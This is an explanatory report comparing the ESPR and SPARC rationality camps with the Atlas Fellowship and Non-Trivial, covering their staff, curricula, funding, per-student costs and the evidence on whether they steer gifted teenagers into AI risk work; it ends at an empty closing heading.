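# The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) compared with SPARC, the Atlas Fellowship and Non-Trivial

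## How ESPR and SPARC work, who runs them and who pays

The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a free ten-day summer camp in the United Kingdom for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19. It teaches applied rationality, which means using tools from probability, decision theory and psychology to form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. FABRIC, a nonprofit in Prague, runs the camp. ESPR began as the European offshoot of an American camp, the Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), and the two still cooperate.

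Both camps grew out of the rationalist community, the network of people around the website LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) who study and practice better reasoning. That network overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. Both groups care a great deal about AI risk work, also called AI safety work, which is research, policy or organizing meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI.

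The Atlas Fellowship (2022 to 2023) and the online program Non-Trivial, two newer programs for teenagers, have similar ties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was a major funder of all four programs. Its staff wrote openly that they hoped the camps would interest gifted students in effective altruism and its causes, including AI risk. This raises the questions of whether such programs do lead people into AI risk work and whether it is right to recruit minors toward it.

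### From SPARC to FABRIC

SPARC has run every year since 2012, its organizers write in *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC* on the crowdfunding site Manifund. In its early years the camp had no legal entity of its own, and CFAR, an American nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops for adults, received and held its money as its fiscal sponsor.

In Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), the foundation named five people as key to the camp. Paul Christiano, a doctoral candidate in computer science at Berkeley, managed the program. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI at Stanford, raised money from companies. Andrew Critch had cofounded CFAR and was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Anna Salamon was CFAR's executive director, and Yan Zhang, who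 directs SPARC today, was a visiting mathematician at Berkeley. Only Salamon drew any pay for the work. The camp had no full-time staff and a budget of about $90,000 in 2015. (Open Philanthropy put its age at three years in 2016, a year or so less than the organizers' own count.)

CFAR took the model to Europe in the summer of 2016. The pilot, EuroSPARC, was an eight-day camp planned for ten instructors and about twenty students, and Open Philanthropy thought it was unlikely to run that year without the foundation's money. The camp took the name ESPR and moved to the UK for 2017 and 2018. In 2019, according to ESPR's *FAQ*, Jan Kulveit became director and operations moved to a new legal entity in Czechia. This ended CFAR's control, and Open Philanthropy's next grant notice described ESPR as newly independent. SPARC stayed under CFAR's sponsorship for several more years and is now a separate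 registered nonprofit.

In 2022, "increased resources" let the Czech team start running several camps a year, according to the *FAQs* of the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). In 2023 the team put all its camps under one brand, FABRIC, and added PAIR, an experimental variant of ESPR about AI and cognition. The Asian Spring Programme on Rationality (ASPR) met in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in February 2024 and February 2025. The Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP) is a joint venture of FABRIC and SPARC that alternates between Europe and the United States. Its March 2024 camp was in Oxford. For 2026, FABRIC lists only ESPR and PAIR.

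### Ten days at camp

Students can apply to both ESPR and PAIR with one form, but can attend only one. ESPR takes students from any country who are at least 16 on the first day, an age limit the organizers attribute to the venue's rules. The programs select for mathematical talent. Many early SPARC students had scored near the top among American entrants in mathematics competitions, and the organizers say one recent class included three former International Mathematical Olympiad contestants. ESPR's organizers also invite applications from students whose passion is philosophy, economics, logic, history or cognitive science.

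Admitted students pay nothing for teaching, food or accommodation, and travel scholarships are available. An ESPR team member meets every minor at the airport, and some staff hold certificates in first aid and crisis intervention. The 2026 camp ran from July 26 to August 5 in a sixteenth-century country house in Somerset with about twenty bedrooms. A camp usually has around 30 students and a dozen staff, all staying in the same building.

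SPARC's *Student life* gives the clearest account of a daily timetable. Seminars of six to eight students, most of them discussions, fill the morning. Electives, activities and free time fill the afternoon, and a guest speaks in the evening. Two rest days have no regular classes, and students choose among outings and activities run by staff and other students. One class covers cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgment. A forecasting class treats Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a probability, as an everyday habit. Students there also practice calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy, so that predictions made with 70 percent confidence turn out right about seven times in ten. Students also compete in rough numerical estimation at a "Fermithon". The 2026 organizers also offer classes on type theory, topology and statistics, and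 one on markets taught by a former trader at the firm Jane Street.

ESPR covers many of the same topics. Its sessions include information theory, cryptography, game theory, communication skills and judgment under uncertainty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the futurist Anders Sandberg are among its past speakers.

Students run much of both camps. At ESPR they have given lectures, taught Go and persuaded the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram to speak to the camp online. SPARC students have built a zip line to carry food between two buildings and folded what the organizers call the largest origami dragon in the world. The organizers want this to give students "agency", by which they mean the sense that one can take on things outside school. They also pay for some student projects after the camp.

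SPARC and ESPR give AI different weight. At SPARC it is one subject among many, but the organizers call their AI literacy teaching "more safety oriented", and staff who have worked at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, teach classes on AI. ESPR's organizers are less explicit about a safety focus. An announcement for an earlier summer, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*, listed "AI safety" in the curriculum. For 2026 ESPR lists "AI evaluation" instead, which usually means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave, though the classes themselves may not have changed.

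PAIR centers on AI. It accepts students aged 16 to 21, though the bar may be higher for the youngest and oldest. It asks for basic programming skills, which the organizers think a motivated applicant can learn in days. Morning classes have covered predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and loss landscapes, a way to picture how a neural network's error changes with its internal settings. Projects take up much of the afternoon. Past students described the program as "a blend of AI, mathematics and introspection". The 2026 camp ran from August 22 to September 1 at the Somerset house.

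SPARC is the American camp of the three. Borderless' directory entry, *SPARC*, lists the 2026 camp as running from July 22 to August 1 at California State University East Bay. Those dates overlap with ESPR's by almost a week, so nobody could have attended both in full.

FABRIC counts support for former students after the ten-day program among its main activities. ESPR's organizers say the alumni community has almost 400 people, most of them still at university or younger. They say it includes composers, startup founders, AI researchers and science fiction writers, but don't give numbers for each group.

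### Who teaches

ESPR lists eleven staff and one senior adviser, Yan Zhang, who directs SPARC and is an assistant professor of mathematics at San Jose State University. CFAR still influences ESPR through Elizabeth Garret, a former instructor, curriculum developer and project manager at CFAR. Stag Lynn attended the first European camp in 2016 and worked as staff from 2017 to 2021.

Four of the eleven work on AI safety or help others do so. Kulveit, the executive director, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, which studies how to make AI serve human interests, and was previously a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tomas Gavenciak is a researcher in the same group. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what computations go on inside neural networks. Anna Gajdova helps run a research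 program on making AI beneficial. Gavin Leech, the camp lead, has a doctorate in AI and runs a research consultancy. The rest include a family therapist who writes fiction, a mathematician who used to organize art camps, and a NASA risk manager who once trained astronauts.

Largely the same people have staffed PAIR. Kulveit directed it in 2023 and 2024, and Mihaly Barasz, an ESPR instructor who earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, has been a director since 2024. PAIR also lists Nanda, Gavenciak and Gajdova as past staff. SPARC's team includes employees of MATS, the interpretability company Goodfire and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. Students at any of the three camps are therefore likely to spend meals and evenings with people who work on AI safety, whatever classes they take. The organizers consider informal conversation a large part of the experience.

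### What the funders paid for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, awarded SPARC a three-year grant in 2015, and Open Philanthropy reproduced the project summary. According to the summary, AI's effect on society depends on who builds it, so the next generation of AI researchers should consist of "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals". The proposed summer program for extraordinarily gifted high school students would cover AI, the correction of cognitive biases and the choice of a career that does good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Two classes would deal specifically with AI's impact on society. The wording ("we propose running") suggests that the applicants wrote the summary, which makes it stronger evidence of their purpose than a donor's hopes would be. However, they were writing in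 2015, for a donor with a known interest in AI.

Open Philanthropy followed in May 2016. It thought highly of several instructors and wanted to free them from logistics, since some of them did other work that it considered important. It was "especially interested" in the possibility that SPARC would make students more aware of effective altruism (EA) and its concerns, including risks from advanced AI. It also reasoned that a stronger camp could interest more of the country's best young mathematicians in EA, and through it in the kinds of work that the foundation tended to fund. The foundation admitted that it could hardly judge the camp's impact so far, because the program was so young and its students were still in high school.

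The EuroSPARC money was part of a larger grant to CFAR, which Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*, an independent database entry, dates to July 2016. Open Philanthropy gave "pipeline-building" as one reason for the grant, because it believed CFAR had already drawn talented people into work on AI risk. It made the grant despite its impression that CFAR's management and operations fell below its usual standard. It planned modest checks on EuroSPARC itself, asking whether the camp had attracted good students, whether they had enjoyed it and whether SPARC's instructors thought it a success.

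Later grant notices are shorter and mostly broader. In *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*, Open Philanthropy said it funded ESPR because it expected the program to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". When it renewed SPARC's grant, it repeated the 2016 sentence about awareness of effective altruism but dropped the words about AI. In 2021 it invited proposals for more outreach to young people and cited SPARC and ESPR as examples of work it had supported. One of the features it looked for was contact between interested young people and those already working to reduce global catastrophic risks, its term for possible worldwide disasters, including those involving AI. By August 2022, the hope stated in Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* was that students would take up projects and ideas related to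 effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC — General Support* places the Czech team's work under building a community of people focused on catastrophic risks.

Good Ventures, the philanthropic vehicle of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money and keeps its own grant records. Its *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* and *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* give the dates of the 2017 and 2018 awards. The table's dates for three other grants are estimates. The $510,000 grant followed ESPR's separation from CFAR, the $4,715,000 grant fits the "increased resources" of 2022, and the third grant uses the FABRIC name, which dates from 2023. The last row is a closing payment that Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* calls an "exit grant".

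| Award date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | CFAR, for SPARC | $304,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2016 | CFAR, for the EuroSPARC pilot | $120,000 within a grant of $1,035,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2017 | CFAR, for ESPR | $340,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
| January 2018 | CFAR, for SPARC | $560,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
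| About 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably 2022 | ESPR, including an alumni residency in London | $4,715,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2022 | CFAR, for SPARC | $700,000 over two years | Good Ventures |
| 2023 or later | FABRIC | $1,436,000 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | SPARC, exit grant | $180,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These awards come to almost $8.9 million, about four-fifths of it for the European side. The money paid for more than a ten-day camp each summer. SPARC's organizers now estimate that a camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or about $450 per student per day at the upper end, while the 2022 grant alone provided $350,000 a year. From the beginning, Open Philanthropy had wanted SPARC to hold more events for former students because it thought these could increase the camp's effect on them. The London residency applied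 the same idea at greater expense.

In the Oxford announcement, the organizers gave a more personal motive, saying they aimed to run the camps that they "would have enjoyed and benefited from as teenagers". This and the funder's account can both be true, since a funder may value a camp for reasons its teachers only partly share. The funder's and organizers' motives are harder to separate for SPARC, because the 2015 proposal included AI safety careers in the plan.

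### Good Ventures leaves and Carina arrives

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which it did not name and which together made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving. It said that it had expanded into too many areas and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more committed to and had time for. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it said the decision did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

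The phrase "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs" comes from a grantee, Non-Trivial. Its December 2024 post, *2024 review, 2025 plans, and funding gap for Non-Trivial*, reported an unexpected shortfall after that exit. The grant records fit this description. SPARC's exit grant dates from August 2024, and Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers* lists a $916,000 exit grant to Non-Trivial in April 2025. If Good Ventures had only wanted to stop funding rationalist projects, Non-Trivial, an online research program, would have been an odd choice to cut. But the funder never published its reasons for this exit, and an aversion to rationalist projects could have contributed to its decision to stop funding the camps.

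SPARC's $180,000 was enough for one more camp and part of a second. Its organizers have since raised $120,000 from "quant sponsors", presumably quantitative trading firms, and turned to Manifund partly because they did not want to depend on those sponsors alone.

FABRIC found a single large replacement in Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic funder whose grant now keeps ESPR and its sister camps free. Non-Trivial and Leaf, a provider of online courses for teenagers, reported in *Help us find and support the world's most talented* (2026) that Carina has also become their multi-year anchor funder and that Leaf's legal entity now houses Non-Trivial. Carina describes its mission as a better system for mathematical talent in the United States, one that "sends more kids from more communities to the frontiers of science and technology". That description doesn't mention effective altruism or AI risk,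 and its focus on American schooling makes FABRIC, a Czech nonprofit with camps in Somerset, a somewhat surprising beneficiary.

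## How the Atlas Fellowship and Non-Trivial differ from the camps

The Atlas Fellowship combined a summer camp with a large scholarship. Non-Trivial runs online research programs instead of a camp, which lets it take several hundred students at a time. Both looked for the same kind of teenager as ESPR and SPARC. Atlas closed after two summers, while Non-Trivial is still running and is free for students.

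### A camp with a scholarship attached

Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and a third cofounder started Atlas in the spring of 2022. In its April announcement, the Atlas Fellowship (2022) offered about 100 students aged 14 to 19, from any country, a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer program. The founders thought that many of the world's problems needed talented people, while talented teenagers were busy trying to impress universities (their example was "rowing to get into Harvard"). Atlas hoped that money and good company would let some of them start on more important things while still at school. It also promised $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later accepted, though nominations played no part in admissions.

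The scholarship had loose conditions. Atlas described it as money for professional development, which could mean tuition, textbooks, travel or living costs during an unpaid internship. Until fellows turned 18, Atlas staff held the money, after tax, in a trust fund. After that, fellows could request part of it each year for a stated purpose and receive the rest after their undergraduate degree, or take it all at once. Atlas offered the yearly option because some universities cut a student's financial aid when the student receives an outside scholarship. A cofounder said the money was for education only, but readers of the terms pointed out that Atlas seemed to have no check on fellows who took the lump sum.

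The camp itself was much like SPARC. The 2022 sessions lasted 11 days at a house beside the University of California, Berkeley. The Atlas Fellowship (2023) reported five programs that year, with 111 fellows from 18 countries, or about 22 per program. Fellows also got career mentoring, help with university applications and access to a $1 million fund for their projects and startups. Atlas also offered smaller awards of $12,000 each to 20 students in India, and of $1,000 and five books each to 500 finalists.

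Atlas applicants in 2023 began with a form that took up to an hour. The next stage was two to five hours of written questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy our food or our music. Those who got through had a half-hour video interview and sometimes more interviews after that. Atlas asked for "fresh and weird arguments" and puzzle solutions instead of polished essays. In one sample puzzle, Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius don't, and Carmen may or may not. The task is to work out whether anyone with the gene is analyzing someone without it. The answer is yes, because if Carmen has the gene, Carmen is analyzing Darius, who lacks it, and if Carmen lacks it, Brett is analyzing Carmen.

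For 2023, Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000. Its core classes covered many of the same subjects as the older camps, including forming accurate beliefs, markets, mathematical modeling and "agency". Atlas listed risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work people can do) as an elective, alongside climate change and ending poverty, but promised on its website that the year's program would have "a special focus on artificial intelligence". One fellow recalled that applicants in 2022 had to analyze an essay on AI risk and write a counterargument.

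Atlas received four grants totaling $13.8 million in 2022 and 2023, more than Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave ESPR and SPARC combined over eight years. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million in March 2022 through the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism. The FTX Future Fund (2022), the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, gave another $5 million. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022 for what Good Ventures called "applied research for developing large-scale talent search", and $2 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)*.

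### The argument about $50,000

In early 2023, a SPARC graduate whom Atlas had turned down asked on an online forum for effective altruists why high school students needed so much money. The critic counted $6.74 million in prizes: $5 million for 100 fellows, $240,000 for the students in India, $500,000 for finalists and the $1 million project fund. With instructors, the venue and travel included, the critic estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. The critic did not explain the estimate, but dividing the first $10 million of grants by 111 fellows gives about $90,000.

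The critic's main point was that SPARC and ESPR had attracted very talented students for years without paying them. The critic asked why the program offered $50,000 if $25,000 would have drawn most of the same applicants, and suspected even $5,000 with no conditions would have worked as well. Friends in the program had also told the critic that many fellows' parents could afford college. The critic thought $50,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, would save more than ten lives.

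Several fellows replied that the scholarship was valuable because they did not have to spend it on tuition. One was considering a gap year abroad at a company that might not pay, and said their parents could afford college but probably would not have funded the gap year. Another had a place at Cambridge but was unsure they could take it up, even with the Atlas money. The second fellow also cited Vollmer's poll of the fellows, which drew 50 to 60 responses. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything and nine already had full scholarships, but 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic objected that students had a reason to say yes if they thought the poll might lead to more money. That is a fair objection to the 36 responses, but it doesn't explain why only seven fellows said their parents were paying for everything.

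Other defenders compared Atlas with the Thiel Fellowship. The Thiel Foundation gives each recipient $100,000 to start a company instead of attending college, and one class had 20 fellows. If Atlas produced similar founders with more altruistic aims, they argued, it could be well worth the cost. Skeptics answered that Thiel's program had been well known for years and was likely to draw stronger applicants. Thiel fellows are also expected to work on their projects full time, whereas most Atlas fellows still had school or university ahead of them. Some Atlas fellows said they had barely touched their scholarships, which may mean that they were saving sensibly or that they didn't need the money yet.

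One defender argued more generally that if a few exceptional people do most of the good in any group, it can be worth paying an extra $45,000 to attract one of them instead of ten students who are merely very good. This only works if the scholarship attracts exceptional students who would not have come to a free camp, and neither side produced a comparison of applicants. Atlas still found plenty of fellows after it cut the award by 80 percent. On the Manifold prediction market question *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*, Vollmer put the total for both years at about 230, which implies roughly 120 in 2023. So $50,000 was probably more than Atlas needed to fill its places, though the later fellows may have been weaker or stronger than the earlier ones.

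Large sums might also attract the wrong applicants. In 2022 another forum writer reported hearing of people who pretended to care about a cause to win grants, and of chat groups about beating the selection process. The writer gave the Atlas scholarship as an example of a prize large enough to tempt people to cheat, but admitted that the evidence was hearsay and still opposed cutting off grants to young people. In puzzles and interviews, ability is harder to fake than enthusiasm. But an Atlas finalist who had also been to a rationality camp said that even honest applicants had to frame their answers to suit the staff, and that this favored students from elite schools.

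### Why Atlas closed

In November 2023 Vollmer announced that Atlas would run no more programs. He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders now seemed unlikely to pay for that. He wrote that the program had helped talented young people start ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". AI was also advancing so fast that he and other staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

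A lack of money alone probably didn't force the decision. Open Philanthropy had awarded the $2 million only seven months earlier, and Vollmer complained about paying for growth, not about keeping a small program running. His admission about results matters more for judging the model, since a founder has every reason to describe results generously. But he didn't say what he had hoped for, so it's hard to tell how far the program fell short.

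### Non-Trivial goes online

Peter McIntyre founded Non-Trivial after five years at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. The FTX Future Fund gave $1 million to launch it. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* describes an eight-week online program in which students aged 14 to 20 in the UK and the European Union would start a research, policy or business project. Each fellow would receive $500, a hundredth of the original Atlas award, and the best projects would share up to $30,000. Applicants did not need to know anything about effective altruism.

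They did have to take a puzzle test. One reader objected that its synonym questions were much easier for native English speakers, and that showing applicants their scores would encourage them to train for the test. Non-Trivial's *Summer program for high schoolers* (2024) advertised a broader mix of sections for later applicants, covering probability, brainteasers and game theory. It also advertised talks by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Peter Singer.

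In 2024 Non-Trivial introduced a course that precedes its fellowship. The course, first called the Finalist Program and now the Research Foundations Program, lasts four weeks. According to Borderless' *Research Foundations Program*, students fill in weekly worksheets, discuss their ideas on Discord, compare global problems and draw up a career plan. The course is partly a way to select students for the summer fellowship, in which they spend eight weeks on their own project with a mentor.

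Leaf and Non-Trivial reported that the Research Foundations Program accepted 532 of its 3,823 applicants (13.9 percent) in 2026, and that 417 finished. The median accepted student scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults on the puzzle test. That was higher than in any earlier cohort, even though Non-Trivial had for the first time excluded applicants it had caught being dishonest. Some applicants evidently cheat for much smaller rewards than Atlas's large scholarships, which critics had blamed for tempting people to cheat.

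The summer fellowship then accepted 137 students from 26 countries, and 125 completed their projects. Non-Trivial said 132 students graduated in 2024, so the fellowship has stayed roughly the same size even though Good Ventures withdrew.

Non-Trivial now gives out most of its money after students have shown some work. Leaf and Non-Trivial's *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students* promised fellows the chance to apply for $1,000 project grants. A small group of "Research Scholars" would then win three scholarships of $10,000 and others of at least $2,000. In 2026, Non-Trivial paid out $21,000 in project grants, $42,000 in scholarships and up to $7,000 in special prizes. Together, these would have covered one Atlas scholarship in 2022 and two in 2023. Atlas chose students for their promise and gave them the money up front. Non-Trivial's approach is cheaper and gives staff more work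 to judge, but it does less for a student who needs money before starting.

### Joining forces with Leaf

Non-Trivial and Leaf initially said they might formally merge their programs in the future. They now share a legal entity but still run separate programs. Jonah Boucher leads both full time, with McIntyre as an adviser.

Leaf teaches students aged 15 to 19 in four online courses: one on AI, one on biology, one on history, and one on mathematics and ethics. Each lasts five weeks and takes about five hours a week. Leaf used to run residential programs too. Its *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that a follow-up study of the 2023 residential fellowship found disappointing results. Leaf then turned to online courses, which it considered cheaper and easier to expand. One disappointing program isn't much evidence against ESPR or SPARC, which have different teachers and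 students, but it shows that a residential program doesn't guarantee a lasting effect.

Unlike the other programs here, Leaf asks families to pay. It has four levels of tuition, from free to a "supporter" rate, and most families were expected to pay about $200. Leaf (2026) reported that 42 percent of families in the winter cohort used the free tier. Tuition from that cohort came to $45,000, about $10,000 more than its direct costs. The summer cohort brought in $59,000, about $18,000 more than its direct costs. These surpluses don't cover all of Leaf's staff and overhead costs, so it still needs donors, but they are unusual in a field that has depended heavily on a few foundations.

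Leaf also finds students for Non-Trivial. It referred 43 winter graduates to the spring Research Foundations Program. Twenty had not applied on their own, and Non-Trivial had rejected the other 23 before they did well at Leaf. The second group's results suggest that five weeks of coursework can reveal ability that an application misses.

### The four programs compared

SPARC has no simple age limit. Borderless' *SPARC Summer Program* says applicants must be in high school or not yet have finished their first year of university, and that SPARC usually accepts students in 11th grade or above. The other entries for SPARC and ESPR describe their recent camps.

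| | ESPR | SPARC | Atlas Fellowship | Non-Trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 16 to 19 | Usually 11th grade to first year of university | 14 to 19 in 2022; 13 to 19 in 2023 | 14 to 20 |
| Format | Residential camp in the UK | Residential camp in California | Residential camp in California, plus a scholarship | Online course, then an online research fellowship |
| Length | Ten days | Ten days | 11 days | Four weeks, plus eight for fellows |
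| Size | About 30 students | Roughly 30 to 35 students | 111 fellows in 2022; about 120 in 2023 | 417 finished the course and 125 the fellowship in 2026 |
| Payment to students | No scholarship | No scholarship | $50,000 in 2022; $10,000 in 2023 | Project grants of up to $1,000; a few scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000 |
| AI content | One subject among many | One subject among many, with an emphasis on safety | AI risk as an elective; special focus on AI in 2023 | Students choose their own topics |
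| Status in late 2026 | Running | Running, but seeking donors | Closed in November 2023 | Running, as part of Leaf's nonprofit |

### What each student costs

SPARC was cheap in its early years. Its 2015 budget was about $90,000 for 30 to 35 students, or roughly $2,600 to $3,000 each for two weeks. That figure excludes much of the teaching's value, because almost all the instructors Open Philanthropy named were volunteers.

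The EuroSPARC pilot of 2016 cost about twice as much per student. The $120,000 from Open Philanthropy comes to $6,000 for each of roughly 20 students. Unlike SPARC's budget, it covered instructors' pay, and it included some money for unexpected costs or CFAR's general use. ESPR's first grant was $340,000 for two years. Good Ventures described a camp of about 40 students, so the grant works out at $4,250 per student if it covered the whole cost.

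The only published estimate of Atlas's full cost per fellow is the critic's, at $80,000 to $90,000. Subtracting the $50,000 scholarship leaves $30,000 to $40,000, at least five times the cost of a EuroSPARC place. Some of that money paid for finalists' prizes and the project fund, so the camp itself cost less. Dividing all $13.8 million in grants by the 230 fellows from both years gives a lower average of $60,000, and the actual average is lower still if Atlas didn't receive or spend all the money.

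Non-Trivial spent about $300,000 on its two programs in 2026, or roughly $720 for each of the 417 students who finished the Research Foundations Program. Those 417 include the fellows, who also receive eight weeks of mentoring and must each cost far more than a student who only takes the course. Dividing the entire $300,000 among the 125 fellows who finished gives $2,400 each, which is still less than a place at SPARC cost in 2015.

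These numbers show only rough orders of magnitude. The camp figures are about a decade old, and prices have risen a good deal since. They also divide budgets by expected or typical class sizes, while the Non-Trivial figure counts only students who finished. Dividing by everyone it accepted would lower that figure to about $560. Later camp grants are also hard to compare because they often paid for more than the camps. A camp gives students beds, meals and ten days of conversation with a dozen adults, while most Non-Trivial students get four weeks of worksheets and online discussion. Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for Non-Trivial said the foundation's estimates put it above the bar for cost-effectiveness, but that judgment depends on what students go on to do as well as on the cost per student.

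## Whether the programs lead teenagers into AI risk work

Some former students of these programs now work on AI risk, and one leads a well-known research team. But nobody seems to have published a study that separates what the programs caused from what such students would have done anyway. The available evidence is mostly alumni counts, satisfaction scores and the recollections of people who had already entered the field, all of which tend to make a program look more effective than it is.

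### The route from camp to career

Christiano (2017) explained SPARC's reasoning in a slide presentation. The camp could find high school students with "a significant probability of becoming top researchers", and more thoughtful researchers would make technology more beneficial. The students were already very good at quantitative thinking, and SPARC would encourage them to think just as rigorously about a much broader range of topics, which might give many of them a head start of several years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (2018), Zhang also listed a strong community and exposure to ideas as goals. Open Philanthropy hoped that learning about effective altruism would also lead students into the kinds of work Open Philanthropy funded.

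In theory, a program picks exceptionally able teenagers, introduces them to AI risk and to people who work on it, and so changes which degrees and jobs they choose. The selection clearly works. Non-Trivial reported that its 2024 fellows who gave their SAT scores averaged 1558 out of 1600, slightly above the average it cited for Harvard. The camps' timetables and staff lists leave little doubt that students learn about AI risk and meet people who work on it. The effect on degrees and jobs matters most, but the only evidence the programs offer for it is students' own reports and lists of where some of them went.

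The effect on degrees may not be large. Buck (2020) argued in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* that hearing about EA early could help people make better decisions. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, replied that the usual advice to gifted teenagers, such as going to a prestigious university and taking quantitative subjects, is already good and widely known, but he thought four more years to consider which problem to work on could be "pretty useful". Another commenter, Peter Hurford, pointed out that students who get interested at school then have four years of university in which they could lose interest.

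### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. It covered people doing, or interested in, work that the foundation's longtermist staff considered a priority, including AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community. The staff asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had mostly come to notice since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offering each $200 to answer questions that took two or three hours, and 217 replied.

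Open Philanthropy reported that respondents first heard about EA or related ideas at a median age of 20 and a mean age of a little over 21. 27 percent had heard of them by age 18, and only 9 percent by age 16. That 9 percent is about 18 people, after excluding the roughly one-tenth of respondents who skipped the question.

Respondents wished they had heard about the ideas sooner, and the best age to learn about them, averaged across their answers, was about 16. Many said that knowing before university would have affected what they studied. According to Open Philanthropy, only five people, about 3 percent of those who answered, wished they had heard later. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, acknowledged that respondents might want to look like ideal effective altruists, or might remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to the ideas than they were. Rose still became more optimistic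 about reaching high school students.

The survey can't support much of that optimism, because nearly everyone in it had ended up interested in the work. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, called the results "primarily data about success stories". Someone who heard about AI risk at 16, found it unconvincing and became an architect had almost no chance of being invited. The roughly 18 respondents who had heard about it by 16 could therefore be 18 out of 50 teenagers who had heard by that age, or 18 out of 50,000. The high response rate doesn't fix this, because the bias comes from who was invited.

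Survey respondents were more likely to report negative feelings about organizations, writings and groups associated with rationalist ideas, and more likely to say that these had affected them badly. Some of the same items still had a fairly high net impact. CFAR was in a second tier, ahead of most items on some measures and behind the leaders on others. The sample also would have missed people whom rationalist groups drove away entirely, so the true share of bad experiences is probably higher.

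The results are more encouraging for the camps' emphasis on meals and evenings with staff. On one measure, respondents gave about 30 percent of the credit for their largest gains in impact to conversations and other dealings with specific people, and 15 percent to books, blog posts and other content. However, they could have had these conversations at any age.

A separate survey of the wider EA community gives less reason to start early. David Moss, who analyzed the 2019 data, said in the discussion of Buck's essay that engagement was highest among people who first got involved at about 20. Those who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, but they were so few that the estimates are uncertain. The survey also covers people who stayed in the community, but if early contact had a large lasting benefit, the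 data might show some sign of it.

### Short visits to schools

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), an earlier project that taught the ideas of effective altruism in schools, published much fuller results than the camps have. Bullock and Low's *A Q1 update and 2018 in review* reports that SHIC instructors gave 106 workshops to 2,580 students in 2018, mostly in and around Vancouver. Most students attended one session of about 80 minutes, in which they compared several charities and chose which would receive a donation. Teachers liked the workshops, and surveys showed small improvements in students' knowledge and attitudes.

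SHIC sent 508 invitations to an advanced workshop, but only 17 students expressed interest and five attended. Only two of those five returned for a second workshop in December. Three months after their workshop, only 37 of 388 students started a follow-up survey, too few to show whether students' new opinions had lasted. SHIC suspended its school visits in 2019.

*High School EA Outreach* (Low et al., 2019) combined SHIC's experience with that of similar projects. One contributor, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than five years of full-time work had gone into them. As a result, three students had become interested enough to join university groups or change careers, which they would not otherwise have done. Another 10 to 20 had cut down on meat or started fundraisers.

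These results are evidence against the idea that exposure is enough, but they are weak evidence about ESPR or SPARC. Buck argued that a few hours of talks would also have produced disappointing results with unselected university students, and that the camps choose their students carefully and keep them for much longer. Low also thought a longer program for very promising students might work. Mayer said good results from SPARC would probably change his mind about highly targeted programs, but SPARC does not appear to have published any.

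### Where former students went

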